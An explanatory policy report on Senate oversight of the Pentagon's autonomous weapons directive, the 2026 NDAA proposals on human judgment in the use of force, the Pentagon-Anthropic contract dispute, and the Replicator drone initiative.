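# Senate oversight of US autonomous weapons policy and the Replicator drone initiative

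## The Senate subcommittee and the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

The Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities is one of seven subcommittees of the US Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). Congress supervises autonomous weapons partly through this subcommittee. Once activated, these weapons can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

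The Pentagon governs autonomous weapons through an internal policy, Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". It issued the directive in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023, seven months before it announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones. The directive is not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). As of early December 2026, the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

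### What the subcommittee oversees

Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, chairs the subcommittee, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat from Michigan, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party (POPVOX, *Armed Services*). Ernst also chaired it in the 116th Congress (2019–2020), according to Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025).

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees*, a page from the 118th Congress (2023–2024), lists the subcommittee's responsibilities as science and technology, special operations, intelligence, counterterrorism, security cooperation, strategic and information operations, homeland defence, and countering weapons of mass destruction. The list does not name autonomous weapons, which fall mainly under science and technology. The subcommittee oversees the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering and the Defense Advanced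 Research Projects Agency, which funds early military research.

Other subcommittees share oversight of autonomous weapons. Airland covers most Army and Air Force procurement, and Seapower covers the Navy and Marine Corps. Readiness and Management Support handles acquisition policy and oversees the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, who must approve certain autonomous weapons before the military uses them. A drone boat can therefore start as a research project under Ernst's subcommittee and pass to Seapower when the Navy buys it.

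### Its tools and their limits

Hearings are the subcommittee's most visible tool. For the fiscal year 2027 budget, it called Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and research officials from the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To receive testimony on the science and technology priorities*. Michael's post makes him one of three officials who must sign off on a new autonomous weapon before development. Senators can question such officials on the record, but a hearing does not oblige the Pentagon to change anything.

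The full committee handles nominations. The officials who approve autonomous weapons under the directive all hold posts that require Senate confirmation, as does the deputy secretary, who can waive the approval requirement. The committee can ask nominees for commitments before it sends their names to the full Senate, but it loses most of that leverage after the confirmation vote.

The committee makes policy mainly by drafting the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law, as AIP's *Senate Armed Services Committee* explains. Subcommittees work on the parts of the bill in their own areas, and the full committee then assembles and approves it. The accompanying committee report explains the bill and often directs officials to brief the committee or study a question. The report lacks the force of law, but officials have good reason to comply because the same senators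 will write the next year's bill.

NDAA text binds the Pentagon only after both chambers pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto). In June 2026, the full Senate committee approved a draft that would put the directive's review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) described the draft's path through Congress as uncertain. Congress can also use the NDAA to require reports, and has used it to demand notice of changes to the directive.

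The last tool is consent to reprogramming, which means moving money Congress has already provided from one defence purpose to another. The Pentagon seeks the agreement of the armed services and appropriations committees in both chambers for moves above set limits. The full Senate Armed Services Committee decides whether to agree, and the subcommittee can only advise it.

The subcommittee cannot pass a law, confirm an official or provide money by itself, and it has no vote on whether a particular weapon goes ahead. Even the full committee can only authorize spending. The NDAA sets policy and approves programmes and spending levels, while a separate appropriations law, written by the appropriations committees, provides the money. If the NDAA authorized $500 million for a drone programme and the appropriations law provided $300 million, the Pentagon would have $300 million to spend.

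### How the directive classifies weapons

The Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how advanced the technology is.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop the attack, and the directive calls this kind "operator-supervised".

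Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one formation of enemy tanks. An operator who sets a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not selected a target, because a model is a type of target and not a discrete set.

The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the weapon in. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, even those that lock on to a target after launch. For these missiles, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the operator chose.

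### Human judgment and testing

Weapons in both categories must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when force is used. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this standard concerns wider human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Much commentary misreads it as requiring a person to approve each strike. The primer quotes a 2018 US government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that fits every case. The service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes how a person can assess the area, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate autonomously.

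The standard is flexible, but it has lacked a clear definition, as Liang points out, so an outsider would struggle to name a weapon that plainly fails it.

The testing rules are more concrete and also cover both categories. Developers must check hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour when the parts of a system interact, check resistance to cyberattack, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram an AI system on new data. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input.

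Testing continues after the first operational trials. When the software changes, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, and a large enough change may require the whole system to go through operational testing again. The directive allows some risk. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

### The senior review

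Unless an exemption applies, autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of the three officials are the same each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
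| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the system, its training and its doctrine have confirmed it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct it quickly |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The timing of the approvals depends on how formal development and fielding are defined. Formal development starts at a set milestone in major programmes and, in others, after the preliminary design review that ends the early technology phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A service can therefore try out a prototype in an exercise without the second approval.

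In March 2019, more than six years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). The Pentagon has disclosed little since. The public record does not show whether this was because the services had built nothing autonomous outside the exempt categories or because they had interpreted those categories broadly.

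### Exemptions and the waiver

The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or anything that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already govern cyber systems.

Other weapons must follow the directive but do not need the senior review:

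- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two defensive exemptions also apply only when the weapon selects equipment, such as incoming missiles or aircraft. An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets gets no exemption. The Pentagon's acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record whenever a programme relies on one of the four exemptions.

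Any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or set an end date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the senior review and its checklist, so the testing rules and the human judgment standard still apply. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver.

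### What changed in 2023

The update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, and much of the new material is procedure. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the update imposed no major new limits but turned a vague review process into one that officials could follow. It added a full-page flowchart and an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises the services on whether a weapon needs review and supports the officials who decide. It also tied the directive to the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

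Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the under secretary for policy, a single under secretary for acquisition and technology, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs approved a weapon at both stages. The Pentagon split the acquisition post in 2018, so different under secretaries now sign at each stage.

Some of the smaller edits matter more than the flowchart, and several tighten the rules. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, went through them line by line (Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*). A weapon with any autonomous mode now clearly needs review unless it is exempt, and so does an approved weapon after substantial changes. The new text also limits where a weapon can operate, in addition to the existing limit on how long. In Scharre's reading, the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

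Other edits loosen the rules. Testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. The defensive exemption no longer requires people to be located with the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. A new exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles, and Scharre noticed that it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks that applies when people are aboard.

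Neither version of the directive bans a class of weapon. Horowitz told reporters this on the day of the release and called the update "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Critics also thought the change was small, and objected to it for that reason. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, its partner in that review, warned that the policy could make such weapons easier to develop.

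### A hypothetical example

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. In the first version of a hypothetical one, the operator watches the video, picks out one missile launcher and confirms the attack. The drone then tracks and strikes the launcher. This version is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it needs testing and a legal review but no senior review.

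Suppose the manufacturer writes new software for the same drone. The operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and chooses "missile launchers" from a menu. The drone searches the box and attacks whatever it identifies as a launcher. The weapon is autonomous because the operator chose only a type of target and the software selected the individual one. An abort button would not change that. The operator-supervised exemptions would not apply either, because they cover defence and this drone searches for targets to attack.

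The service would need approval before formal development and again before fielding, unless it obtained a waiver, even though the airframe, camera and warhead are unchanged. The directive expressly covers autonomous weapons made by modifying non-autonomous ones. The drone would still need review if it kept the old confirm-each-target setting as an option. If a later update added trucks to its target types, or prepared it for cities instead of open desert, the service would have to consider whether the change was substantial enough to require both approvals again.

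The first approval is hard to apply to this case because formal development starts after a preliminary design review, which a software update may never have. The second is harder to skip, since the updated drone cannot enter operational use without it.

### The dispute over the definitions

The example also exposes an ambiguity in the directive, which defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive's flowchart also refers to intended use. Suppose the drone came with software that could select its own targets, but the service ordered crews to confirm every one. The service could cite this wording to argue that the weapon is semi-autonomous because of how it intends to use it. An opponent could also cite the directive's text, arguing that the ability to select targets amounts to an autonomous mode, whatever the orders are.

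*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, while the decision to strike is moving into software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. The paper proposes extending the definition to any software agent that can select and engage targets, whether it is inside a munition or controls it from outside. Bondar and Mande favour faster adoption of autonomy, but their definition would send much more software into a review process that had handled no weapons by 2019.

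The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 NDAA would go further in one respect by having the Pentagon revise the directive to cover AI that helps plan operations or recommends targets, even where a person makes the final choice. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" and noted that the Pentagon had used such tools to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

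Few of these critics want to rewrite the policy from scratch. Before the 2023 update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that related Pentagon policy left terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems" undefined, but it saw no need for a broad rewrite. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, takes the same position on the current text. The case for an update is stronger than the case for an overhaul. Asking who selects the target gives a clear answer for both versions of the drone, and it would work equally well for software that commands a hundred of them. The word "intended" is a narrower problem, which the Pentagon could fix by stating whether a weapon's category depends on what it can do or on how crews are ordered to use it.

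## Who should set the rules, the Pentagon or Congress

The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress. Until 2026, Congress mostly asked for information. Three NDAAs in a row require the Pentagon to tell the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers what it does under the directive (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). In June 2026, the Senate committee went further and drafted its own rules.

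### What the Pentagon must report

| Law | What the committees receive | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 NDAA, section 251 | A briefing on any change to the directive and the reasons for it | Within 30 days of the change |
| 2025 NDAA, section 1066 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received a waiver | Every year through 2029 |
| 2026 NDAA, section 1061 | A written notice of each waiver, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days of the waiver |

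None of these duties lets Congress block a change to the directive. The Pentagon could rewrite it, apply the new version the same day and brief the committees four weeks later. To reverse the change, Congress would have to pass a bill, which the president could veto.

The committees can press for answers in smaller ways, such as withholding travel money. The Senate committee's 2027 bill would limit the Air Force secretary's travel funds until officials give a briefing on a laboratory project, according to the table of contents in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Congress could do the same when a report on autonomous weapons is late.

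The committees should learn from the annual report whether any weapon has gone through the senior review since 2019, when the Pentagon said none had needed it. It is unclear whether any of these reports is public. Waiver notices must be unclassified, though they may include a classified annex, but they go to the committees, which don't have to publish them.

Basumallik and colleagues also found a gap in the waiver rule. The Pentagon must state how long it expects a waiver to last, but it does not have to tell Congress if it later extends the waiver. Waivers from earlier years might not appear in the annual reports either, so a waiver for an urgent need could last for years after one notice. They suggest requiring an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected end, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

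### The May 2026 hearing

The subcommittee discussed the directive on May 19, 2026, at its budget hearing with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. Ernst said the whole committee largely supported the Pentagon's direction on autonomous warfare. But she said the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate", and that it wanted far more money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took on Replicator's work. She asked if the Pentagon had formally reviewed whether its rules were keeping up.

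According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, Michael replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and that the Pentagon's policy office would lead the work. He gave two examples of what new rules would have to cover. After the war with Iran, the Pentagon wanted autonomous systems that could find and defeat mines. It also wanted a space-based interceptor for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence system, that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile released decoys. Michael said weapons like these carry different levels of risk. The directive had received one major update in more than 13 years, and he expected the policy to change more often in future.

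Slotkin was more concerned with who writes the rules. She wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, but she did not think a private company should decide how the military uses it. She said Congress should provide the "left and right limits". She compared AI with nuclear weapons, which the government paid for and Congress oversaw closely, even though the Soviet Union was willing to do things that the United States was not. Companies are now doing the leading work in AI, and she thought this made it more important for Congress to act.

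Testimony from Chris Manning, the Army's research official, supported her point about companies. Manning said the Army had accepted some risk in its own funding for autonomy and planned to draw on commercial investment instead.

Ernst's position fell between the other two. She wanted "proper oversight" but did not want the Pentagon to mistake it for opposition. She agreed with Michael that the policy should change with the threat and the technology, but she did not say whether Congress should write any of it into law.

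### The dispute with Anthropic

Slotkin's remark about companies referred to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The military was using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified systems and in operations against Iran. The two fell out in February 2026 because the Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic would not agree. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk and gave the military services 180 days to remove its products.

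At the hearing, Michael said the contract barred the military from using Claude to manage battles, develop weapons, direct interceptions or target an adversary's military infrastructure. He added that the Pentagon doubted Anthropic was a reliable partner because the company had asked about its software's use in the US raid to capture Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela. Anthropic was not a witness. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, pointed out that some of these limits had not been public and got Michael to promise to show him the contract.

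Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the supply chain designation, which rests on a law about sabotage and subversion by an adversary. Kelly asked why troops were still using Claude in a war if it posed that danger, and how the Pentagon could justify the label if it did not. Michael answered that the Pentagon had frozen the software so nobody could change it in the middle of a battle. That answer addresses the risk of a malicious update but does not explain why a disagreement over terms of use amounts to a risk of sabotage.

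Michael and Slotkin did agree that a supplier should not set the military's rules. Michael said that every other major AI company had accepted "all lawful use cases". Those contracts add no limits beyond the law. The law of war still applies, but the main US rules written specifically for autonomous weapons are in the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The dispute therefore strengthened the case for a statute, because without a company's restrictions, more depends on the government's rules.

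### The June memorandum

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, dated June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The aims were to keep up with AI's capabilities and to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Yearly reviews are close to what Michael had asked for in May. They could also lead to yearly briefings to Congress, since section 251 applies to every change to the directive.

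The order did not specify whether the new rules should be tighter or looser, but Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy suggests looser. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI that does not fully do what its users intend.

The 90 days ended on September 3. No revision of the 2023 directive appears to be public as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a revision without publishing it. If it finished one, section 251 would have required it to brief the committees within 30 days, so some senators might know what changed.

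### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA five days after the memorandum and approved it 18 to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026). The bill, S. 4784, addresses autonomous weapons mainly in section 1647, which covers policy on autonomous weapons and on acquiring AI, and section 1653, which covers human oversight of the use of force.

The text keeps the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a second one. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Liang lists the features that the bill would require to make this possible:

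- operators can supervise the system, and can intervene or stop it;
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control;
- the system gives its controllers enough data to monitor it;
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

Systems would also have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy. The bill would write the directive's existing review process into law and add testing criteria. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The same year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

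A new incident repository would collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which can show a fault before anyone is hurt. Liang does not describe the repository as public, so its value to outsiders would depend on what the Pentagon or the committees released.

The bill would also ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. Another provision would bar the military from using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

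The bill is less strict than that headline suggests. It would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but not autonomous weapons themselves. That standard does not require a person to approve each strike. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

Accounts differ on where the text came from. Liang traces most of it to a bill that Jack Reed, the full committee's senior Democrat, and Chris Coons, his counterpart on the defence appropriations subcommittee, introduced on June 8. Others credit an amendment by Kelly. Both accounts are probably partly right. LegiScan's *US SB4707* (2026) lists a bill with the same date, two Democratic sponsors and a title that covers "maximizing autonomy" and the review of autonomous weapons, which fits the Reed-Coons bill. The other key phrase appears in the title of Kelly's *Ultimate Human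 Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced on June 4, and Liang also found substantial parts of that bill in the committee's text. The Republican majority accepted the language into its base draft, so it was not purely a Democratic proposal by the time the committee voted.

### The House bill and the other proposals

The House bill, H.R. 8800, would leave the drafting to the Pentagon. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon one year to update its policy, including the directive, compared with 90 days under Trump's order. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and set out how to identify the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. The House text includes rules for AI targeting and planning tools, so it covers a wider range of software than the current directive, but it puts fewer rules directly into law than the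 Senate text does.

Several Democratic senators wrote separate bills. Slotkin's, which she described at the hearing, would keep a person involved in life-and-death decisions, require a human decision to launch nuclear weapons and prohibit domestic surveillance. Kelly's bill, which he wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, would set requirements for human judgment in the use of force. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which the Senate committee left out. A ban only on AI making launch decisions would still let software recommend nuclear targets. Liang found that the other senators' proposals were also more specific about domestic surveillance than the committee's text.

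Adam Schiff of California proposed a more detailed bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It uses the directive's categories but applies its rules to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. For each engagement or class of engagements, the Pentagon would have to identify a commander who is accountable under military and international law, however much the AI contributed. That commander would have to review the case before the weapon attacked an unauthorized type of target or moved well outside its area.

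Schiff's bill would also limit the Pentagon's freedom to change its principles. It refers to the 2020 AI ethics principles "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so later edits would not weaken the legal requirement. The Pentagon would have to publish any revision 30 days before it took effect, whereas Section 251 allows it to wait until 30 days afterwards.

The provision on lost communications would be the hardest for the military, because enemy jamming is one of the main reasons to build an autonomous drone. It would bar an uncrewed weapon that lost contact with its operator from selecting and engaging targets that an operator had not already selected. The wording is also unclear. It covers individual targets, groups and types of target, so lawyers could argue over whether choosing "missile launchers" from a menu counts as selecting a target. If it does, the hypothetical drone from the previous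 section could keep hunting for launchers after losing contact. If it does not, jamming would stop the drone's attacks.

### Does the human judgment standard limit anything?

On its own, the standard limits very little, because the Pentagon decides what counts as "appropriate" for each weapon. If Congress put the same word into a statute, the Pentagon could not delete it, but engineers still would not know from it what to build, or commanders what to refuse. The new phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", is similarly weak, because the military already holds commanders responsible for the force they order, and a commander can be responsible for an attack without any real chance to prevent a mistake.

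The features in the Senate text do more. An inspector can check whether a drone has a way to stop an attack and whether it stored the data behind its choice of target. The hypothetical drone would need both, and its developers would have to decide what the fail-safe does when jamming cuts the link. They might program the drone to fly home or dive into an empty area. The Senate text would also add a legal duty to keep a record that investigators could examine afterwards.

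Michael's interceptor is a harder case. It has 90 seconds to hit a missile, which may leave a person no time to review the target and intervene. People would then have to make their judgments earlier, when they decide when to switch the system on, which launches it may attack and how to avoid mistaking a space launch for an attack. Requiring a person to approve each shot could make the defence useless. This is the best argument for a flexible standard, but it does not support the same flexibility for a drone that has an hour to search for trucks near a town. A law could set different requirements according to the time available and the danger to people. The Senate text appears to apply one general standard to both weapons.

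### Would a law slow the weapons down?

The Pentagon already has to follow the directive, so writing the existing review into law should add little delay. No public evidence shows that the review has delayed a weapon. The new testing and record-keeping duties could take more time, depending largely on the testing office. If Congress gave that office more work after a two-thirds budget cut, weapons could wait longer for tests or receive weaker ones.

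Waivers are a bigger uncertainty because, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, the Senate text does not directly address them. It is unclear whether the existing waiver would survive once the review became law. If it did not, a service that needed a new weapon during a war might have to complete the full review or ask Congress for an exception. Congress could avoid this by keeping the waiver and its current 30-day notice.

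The more serious objection is that laws are slow to change. Michael wanted rules that could follow the technology, and the Pentagon can revise a directive in months. Congress could correct a bad rule in the annual NDAA, but only if both chambers agreed. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a law that expires after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit it. That would reduce the risk of outdated rules, but protections would lapse if Congress failed to renew them.

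These objections apply much more to detailed engineering rules than to basic limits. Congress has good reason to ban letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and to require records of who authorized an attack and why the weapon selected its target. Neither law is likely to need yearly revision. Test methods change faster, so the House approach of setting requirements and letting the Pentagon write the details makes more sense for them.

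### Where the bills stood in December 2026

A Senate motion to begin debate on S. 4784 fell short of the required 60 votes on July 14, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Democrats blocked it even though the bill's autonomous weapons text drew heavily on their own proposals. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212. The next day, the Senate withdrew its motion to take up S. 4784 (BillTrack50, 2026), and a new motion followed on July 27.

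No final text of the NDAA appears to be public as of early December, so it is not known which of the autonomous weapons provisions will survive. In November, Senate appropriators released a draft of the separate Pentagon funding bill. Their summary, *Defense, 2027*, still referred to the NDAA by its Senate bill number, which suggests that it had not become law. POGO (2026), a group that monitors government spending and misconduct, described the NDAA as "almost done" in an undated review. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the House's work on the bill but no compromise with the Senate.

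The Pentagon is moving ahead with a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command while Congress negotiates. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, as Vincent reported on December 2 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). If negotiators drop both chambers' provisions, the Pentagon will keep control of the rules for the command's weapons, and Congress will still have only the reporting requirements it has passed since 2023.

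## Replicator and the dispute over money and secrecy

The Pentagon was trying to buy autonomous systems in large numbers well before the bills of 2026. On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defence, announced the Replicator initiative at a defence industry conference. Its goal was to field "attritable autonomous systems" in the "multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months (quoted in Greenwalt 2023, *DOD's Replicator Program*). "Attritable" means cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. The 24-month deadline fell in August 2025.

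Hicks said Replicator was meant to overcome China's biggest advantage, its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The United States would respond with platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. These would supplement, not replace, aircraft carriers and other expensive systems.

In a second speech nine days later, Hicks said the Pentagon would pool programmes the military services had already funded rather than ask for new money in fiscal year 2024, which began that October (C4ISRNET's *Replicator drone program does not require new money, Hicks says* (2023)).

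"Autonomous" has a looser meaning in Replicator than in the directive. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists Hicks's examples of what the initiative could include, such as pods of sensors, supply vehicles and communications satellites. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to many of these.

### How it was meant to work

Hicks ran Replicator with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, through a steering group that met every three months. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, coordinated the work between meetings. The military services nominated systems and kept control of their own programmes.

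Replicator saved time mainly by doing several steps at once. Normally a regional command asks for a capability, the Joint Staff confirms the need, and a service checks that the proposed system meets it. This can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials settled such questions together on a secure call, while others studied factory capacity and looked for contracts they could reuse. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, about four months after the launch.

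These details come from *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026), a history that Hicks wrote with her former speechwriter. It is the fullest public account of Replicator's first year, but both authors have an interest in the initiative's reputation.

### The case for Replicator

Replicator's supporters made a military argument and a bureaucratic one. On military grounds, they first argued that if the United States spread its firepower over thousands of cheap systems, China would have to find and destroy many targets, and no single loss would matter much.

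Cheap systems can also make defence expensive. If a US drone cost $100,000 and the missile used to shoot it down cost $1 million, each successful shot would cost China ten times what the United States lost, but the drone would get through if China held fire.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute doubted that this would work near Taiwan. He told a House hearing that China would be fighting close to home and could produce targets more cheaply than the United States could produce successful shots. He still wanted the drones, but to give commanders new tactics that China had not planned for. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, put more weight on quantity. He told the same hearing that Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and could replace them because they were cheap.

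The bureaucratic argument for Replicator was that the Pentagon buys weapons too slowly. Scharre said major programmes take an average of 11 years from their start to first operational use. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute said the decisions and funding needed before a programme can start take almost eight more years. Hicks wanted to use Replicator to show that the Pentagon could do this in two years, and then apply the same process to other weapons.

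### Why so little was public

Hicks and Sherman describe two purposes for the secrecy. Before the launch, they kept the plan to a small group so that nobody in the Pentagon could delay or weaken it. After the launch, they wanted China to know the goal and the deadline, which might deter it, but not which systems the Pentagon was buying or how it would use them.

The second purpose is easier to defend. Clark told the House in written answers that an invasion force could sweep undersea drones like mines and shoot surface drones with guns. If China had known which kind was coming first, it could have prepared the right defence. Within days of the launch, Chinese state television broadcast a segment on Replicator with a hologram of Hicks. The Pentagon also checked suppliers' cybersecurity before naming them.

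Secrecy hurt the companies that Replicator depended on, because start-ups needed to show investors that the Pentagon would buy their products. DIU pushed for more announcements than Hicks allowed. In December 2023, executives who had met Hicks complained anonymously to Politico that the effort was disorganized and confusing.

Some details were missing because Hicks announced Replicator before anyone had chosen the systems. For the first four months, the Pentagon could not have named them even in a classified briefing.

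### The House hearing of October 2023

The best-known public challenge came from the House Armed Services subcommittee on cyber, information technology and innovation. On October 19, 2023, its chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, said that almost two months after the launch, his committee, industry and the public were "still left without any details". He wanted to know what Replicator needed to succeed, whether it was feasible and which Chinese capabilities it was meant to counter. He also said more than once that he wanted it to work, according to the hearing transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024).

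All three witnesses were outside experts. Gallagher and the senior Democrat, Ro Khanna of California, asked for Hicks to testify, ideally with the head of DIU. Khanna and Clark both said the prospect of the hearing had led the Pentagon to start briefing people. Elissa Slotkin, then a House member, sat on the panel, though the transcript records no questions from her.

Gallagher's complaint was fair, although the Pentagon could not yet have told him which drones it would buy. Hicks and Sherman write that their team had estimated the cost before the launch, at about $500 million in each of the first two years. Hicks did not make the $1 billion total public until March 2024. With an approximate figure, Congress would have known how much money the Pentagon needed to find, without China learning much about the weapons.

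Greenwalt's criticism was about the deadline. He testified that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting it, except in limited cases outside the normal rules. But he did not think the goal was hopeless, because Congress had already given the Pentagon faster tools. A contract called an "other transaction" can take about 30 days and avoids the protests that losing bidders often file. Rapid acquisition authority lets officials move money before notifying Congress.

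*Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler 2025) describes how DIU used other transaction agreements for Replicator. These dealt with slow contracting, but the Pentagon still needed Congress to approve most of the money.

Clark described a software problem that connects Replicator to the directive. He said commanders would need a chance to decide whether a system used lethal force, which would require complicated control software that the Pentagon would have to keep updating after it fielded the drones. The Pentagon planned to leave much of Replicator's software integration to the services, which Clark said do not work together well.

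### Would missiles pay for the drones?

Gallagher's biggest worry was that "no new money" meant taking money from munitions. If the Pentagon could rush only one thing in 18 months, he would have chosen long-range missiles, such as anti-ship missiles. Clark agreed that the risk was real. He said officials looking for money midyear tend to turn to purchasing accounts with unspent funds, and munitions accounts often have some.

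The witnesses disagreed about whether using munitions money for the drones would be a mistake. Clark said he would give up perhaps three to six missiles to get the drones started as a hedge against an invasion of Taiwan. Scharre opposed using any munitions money. He pointed out that years of unstable funding had already weakened missile production, and suggested taking the money from ground forces or older short-range aircraft.

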